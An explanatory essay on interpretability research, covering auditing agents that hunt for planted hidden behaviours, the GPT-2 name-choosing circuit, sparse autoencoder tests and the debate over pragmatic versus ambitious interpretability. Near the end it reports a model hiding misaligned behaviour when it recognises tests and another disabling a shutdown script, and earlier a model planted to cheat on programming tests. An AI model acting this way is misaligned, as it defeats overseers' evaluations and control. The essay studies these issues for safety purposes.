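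With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The researchers then added tools that read or alter the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. The average effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of interpretability tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
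| From example conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. In one, a second AI system wrote many varied text openings for the model to continue outside its usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Sparse autoencoders did help with some behaviours. In the easiest version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts without the autoencoder and in eight with it, because the active features pointed to regulation and the agent then asked about it. But with the text-continuation tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed directly relevant features for the input formats of programming competitions, but the agent didn't work out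 what they meant and asked generic questions about puzzles.

Guo and colleagues found a similar gap when they used a language model in place of human auditors to decide whether another model had seen toxic comments in training. The three most important sparse autoencoder features contained almost all the information needed, but showing them raised the auditing model's accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five features raised it by 4.

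Both results come from AI systems, so they don't show what a trained researcher could do with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues say that agents may have less trouble using the tools as they become more capable, and much stronger agents already exist. It is also unclear, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), whether a tool that helps find planted flaws would help find flaws that arise naturally.

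### What the law requires for one person

Someone refused a loan wants to know why the bank refused them, not how its model works in general. EU law also requires explanations specific to the person affected. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result could meet this requirement, but sending her a complicated formula would not.

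Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a related right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Neither rule requires attribution scores, an account of the network's circuits, or a test of whether applicants understand the explanation. A lender could give the explanation that the court suggested by changing the applicant's data and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

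### The missing trial

The studies agree more than their main results suggest. Explanations help people find a fault they can recognise on sight if the explanations cover a case where it appears, as in the newsgroup header and snow examples. They help much less with everyday decisions, where people shown only the model's prediction do about as well on average. There is only weak evidence that explanations help people find faults that nobody suspects.

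None of these studies tested whether explanations help professional model auditors find a fault that arose by accident. Such a trial would need sound models as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a tool that made people reject every model would look successful. It would randomly assign auditors to attribution, mechanistic tools, a readable model of similar accuracy, or only the ability to query the model, and give each group the same amount of time. If 35% of auditors succeed by querying alone, the trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The total of about 680 auditors helps explain why researchers have turned to AI agents instead.

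## Can a mechanistic explanation be checked?

A mechanistic explanation describes what particular parts of a network do, so researchers can test it by changing those parts and observing the output. Nanda and colleagues did this with the network that adds modulo 113, and the results matched their explanation almost perfectly. But that network does only one small task. In a language model, the same parts contribute to many tasks, and several of the problems with attribution methods recur in a new form.

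### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

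They measured the strength of this preference by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the last step turns scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about $e^{3.56}\approx 35$ times as likely as the wrong one.

A person could do the task by finding all the names, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does much the same:

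1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, supply the same information.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) pass this on, so that the next heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

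To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the answer with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output for a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names, and did this only along chosen routes. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered. They then checked separately what each group of heads does. When they simulated a name-mover head attending to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

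Induction heads normally help a model continue a pattern, but here, surprisingly, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Knowing what a component usually does is therefore not enough to know what it does in a new task. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output serves as a pointer.

### Removing parts of the model

Researchers often test a component by knocking it out, which requires choosing a replacement for its output. Zero is as arbitrary as a black baseline image in an attribution method, since later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead used the component's average output over sentences with three different names. Averaging over their normal test sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because one name always appears twice in them. Choosing a replacement raises the baseline problem again, but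 the choice is easier to defend here because the task determines which information must be removed.

Redundancy can also mislead a knockout test. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This test alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter. Saturation misleads attribution methods in the same way. The researchers suspect that the backup heads exist because training randomly switched off parts of the model. They also found heads that lower the score of the right name, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong.

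Their final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which is 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a sentence position. They tested it in three ways. In these tests, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it knocked out, and $K$ is a set of heads to remove.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
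| Faithfulness | Whether the circuit does as well as the model, $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ | 0.46 apart, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | Whether the two stay alike when both lose the same heads, $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ | Small for random sets and whole groups, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a deliberate search |
| Minimality | Whether each head matters once certain others are gone | Every head changes the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference |

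The completeness test is meant to catch redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either can do the task. A circuit with one copy would match the model, but if researchers removed that copy from both, only the model would still succeed. The figure of 3.09 is 87% of the model's full logit difference, so the circuit fails this test badly for some sets of heads. Most of those sets mix heads from several groups, and nobody has explained why those sets matter.

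A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name, came within 0.1 of the model's performance. It therefore scored higher on faithfulness than the full circuit, even though it left out more of the mechanism. A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can do the task, but not that the model does it that way.

The account also leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Knocking out any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

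The best evidence for the circuit is a prediction about when the model should fail. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the right name too should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, given enough effort. They also didn't fully understand the failure, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original test sentences never contained.

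### Different explanations of the same network

More than one explanation might get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

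They first searched for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then labelled the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, requiring every label to fit the unit's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid labellings.

A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is the average of the two inputs:

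| Inputs | Activation | "On" means above 0.25 | "On" means above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | On | Off |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | On | Off |
| 1, 1 | 1 | On | On |
| **The unit computes** | | **OR** | **AND** |

Both readings fit, and if the later units also have labels that fit, both explanations pass.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that might hold its intermediate results. To test a choice of units, they run the network on one input, overwrite those units with the values they take on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is demanding because it checks the steps as well as the answer. Yet with just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements of intermediate results in the same network that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

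Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the task. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few cases that could show an explanation is wrong. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, since a circuit that omits a working duplicate should fail it, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the OR and AND readings. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

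Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. Similarly, if two explanations of a network agree about every input and every intervention, someone who wants to predict or control the network can use either. The choice matters when the explanations agree on everything researchers have tried but differ on something they haven't. For example, if only one explanation includes deception, an auditor who wants to know whether the model is deceiving its users can't treat the two as interchangeable.

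### Features in models that have learned nothing

The random-weights test that some saliency maps failed has a counterpart for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

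The researchers then scored the features by a standard automatic method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. Using only that description, it then judges whether marks on certain words correctly show where the feature is active. In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained one. The random copies of the smallest models scored lower. As a check, the researchers also ran a trained model on noise, giving each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

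The descriptions of the random models' features can still be correct. Text has structure of its own, since most words are rare, and a random network can pass on enough information about each word for an autoencoder to recover it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe correctly, but it doesn't reflect anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The usual scores don't measure this difference, so a high average doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model computes with.

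*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often compared designs by how well they reconstruct activations, but this result shows that this measure can be a poor indicator of whether the features are right.

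### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

An imperfect set of features could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in people's requests to a chatbot. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples.

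The team expected the probe to do well on prompts like those in its training data. They hoped the autoencoder would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They tested both on new prompts containing new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to repeat that text in capitals.

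Given a harmful and a harmless prompt from the new collections, the probe ranked the harmful one higher 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but lost accuracy on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

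The features did help the team find a fault in their data. One feature that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison. They admit that this made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the removal probably helped the probe too.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept or whether "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few basic concepts. They didn't regard one task as decisive, but other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods did as well as autoencoders, even at finding misleading patterns in data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler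 detectors didn't consistently improve results. The DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept the tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Attribution graphs for a quarter of prompts

Attribution graphs trace how features inside a model lead to a particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and report that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts". The examples they publish are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

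The graph describes a replacement model built from readable features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervention. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers labeled groups of features before seeing such results, so they could not adjust the labels to fit.

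Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

Their poem experiment meets that standard. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed them there and strengthened a feature for "green", the last word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model chose candidate rhymes for this poem in advance. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. For the rest, they can't tell whether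 the model didn't plan or the features didn't capture its planning.

A tool that succeeds one time in four is useful for generating hypotheses, since each success can reveal something unexpected, but it is poorly suited to certifying a model, because a dangerous mechanism could be at work in the other three quarters of cases.

### Whether an explanation holds on other inputs

Most of these tests use inputs like the ones that produced the explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe two cases in which an explanation held up less well on other inputs. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but on another dataset the same neuron responded to different kinds of sentence. In 2023, a DeepMind team identified components that seemed to carry out a particular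 task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too.

The name-completion circuit may have similar limits. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, and found that some of the heads directly affecting the answer attended to neither name. An explanation can therefore fail for a related model as well as for new inputs.

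Barez and colleagues list generalisability, incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems. They propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims, and cite other recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. Saliency maps carry the same risk, and a detailed circuit diagram may be even more persuasive than a heatmap.

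### The dispute over aims

Hendrycks and Hiscott expect these failures. Their essay replies to Amodei, who hopes for something like an MRI scan of a model. They compare large models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. They also argue that a model with terabytes of weights can't be reduced to a paragraph a person can keep in mind. If it could, they suggest, people could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary that keeps only the main patterns leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

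The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be short even if the model is huge, as the account of induction heads is. Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by a record that includes saliency maps, the method mechanistic researchers wanted to distance themselves from. But their point about rare cases is hard to answer, and the circuit for names illustrates it, because the analysis does not cover sentences with two repeated names.

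Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than how they are organised.

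Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, has moved part of the way towards this position. In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering (Nanda 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team did so because progress had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders kept leaving large errors that showed no sign of going away, and backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 made it hard to learn much from knocking parts out. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders rebuild activations, and thinks it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks.

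Its main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. This simple method did not require a full account of the mechanism, and autoencoders did no better. The result still needs checking, because side effects of the intervention might themselves cause bad behaviour.

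The team judges methods by tasks like this, which stand in for problems with future models, and starts with the simplest method available. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They added a sentence giving shutdown priority, and the model then always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

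In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of complete understanding. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to repairing software by changing settings until it works, which leaves the programmer with no idea when it will break again. Future models may differ greatly from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

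Gao also argues that complete understanding is a measurable goal. In causal scrubbing, for example, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the replacement makes no difference, then measure how much the model's performance drops. According to Gao, the strictest tests that researchers could devise gave every existing method a score of exactly zero in late 2025, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement. Weight-sparse transformers are Gao's evidence of progress. Their circuits need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for a behaviour roughly as complex as choosing the name, for which the GPT-2 circuit uses 1,664 channels (26 heads with 64 each). The sparse circuits also pass a stricter knockout test, which uses averages over all the training text instead of a few templates. But Gao's group trained those networks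 to be simple, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could explain an ordinary model with such a small circuit.

One reply to Gao's post objects that a complete answer to any question about a model would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Another defends Gao by arguing that a model trained against a simple warning signal may learn to hide the signal, while deeper understanding might be harder to evade. A mathematician asks whether there might be a valid explanation for each small region of the data but no single explanation that covers them all.

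So far the evidence favours the pragmatic position on what is useful now. It doesn't refute the ambitious position, since the repeated failures may be due to the methods rather than the networks. The ambitious position assumes that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture without which the project would be hopeless. Hendrycks and Hiscott in effect deny the principle.

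Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set out what a mechanistic explanation has to be:

- Model-level: it explains the network itself.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces the steps from input to output.
- Falsifiable: some observation could prove it wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Wang and colleagues' 87% measures behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is a better target, but the small XOR networks show that checking intermediate steps can still leave more than one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation. If they are right, present tests can't reliably identify it.

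### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct test of a mechanistic explanation would be to predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers would write down their explanation, and a separate group would then choose new inputs, including different formats of the same task. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of people who had only queried the model, since simple methods have often matched complicated ones. They should also be exact. Wang and colleagues expected more errors when both names were repeated, based on the name circuit, but a fuller account would have predicted the error rate of 23.4%.

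Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a network and ask others to find it. Training the network to perform a task isn't enough, because the task doesn't determine the mechanism, as the many explanations of XOR show. Researchers would have to set the weights by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for their curve detectors, and hide the result in a larger network. Hand-written mechanisms are probably tidier than learned ones, so recovering them wouldn't prove that a method works on ordinary models. Failing to recover them would be much more informative. The test should also include networks with random weights and no planted mechanism, to expose methods that find a convincing circuit in any network.
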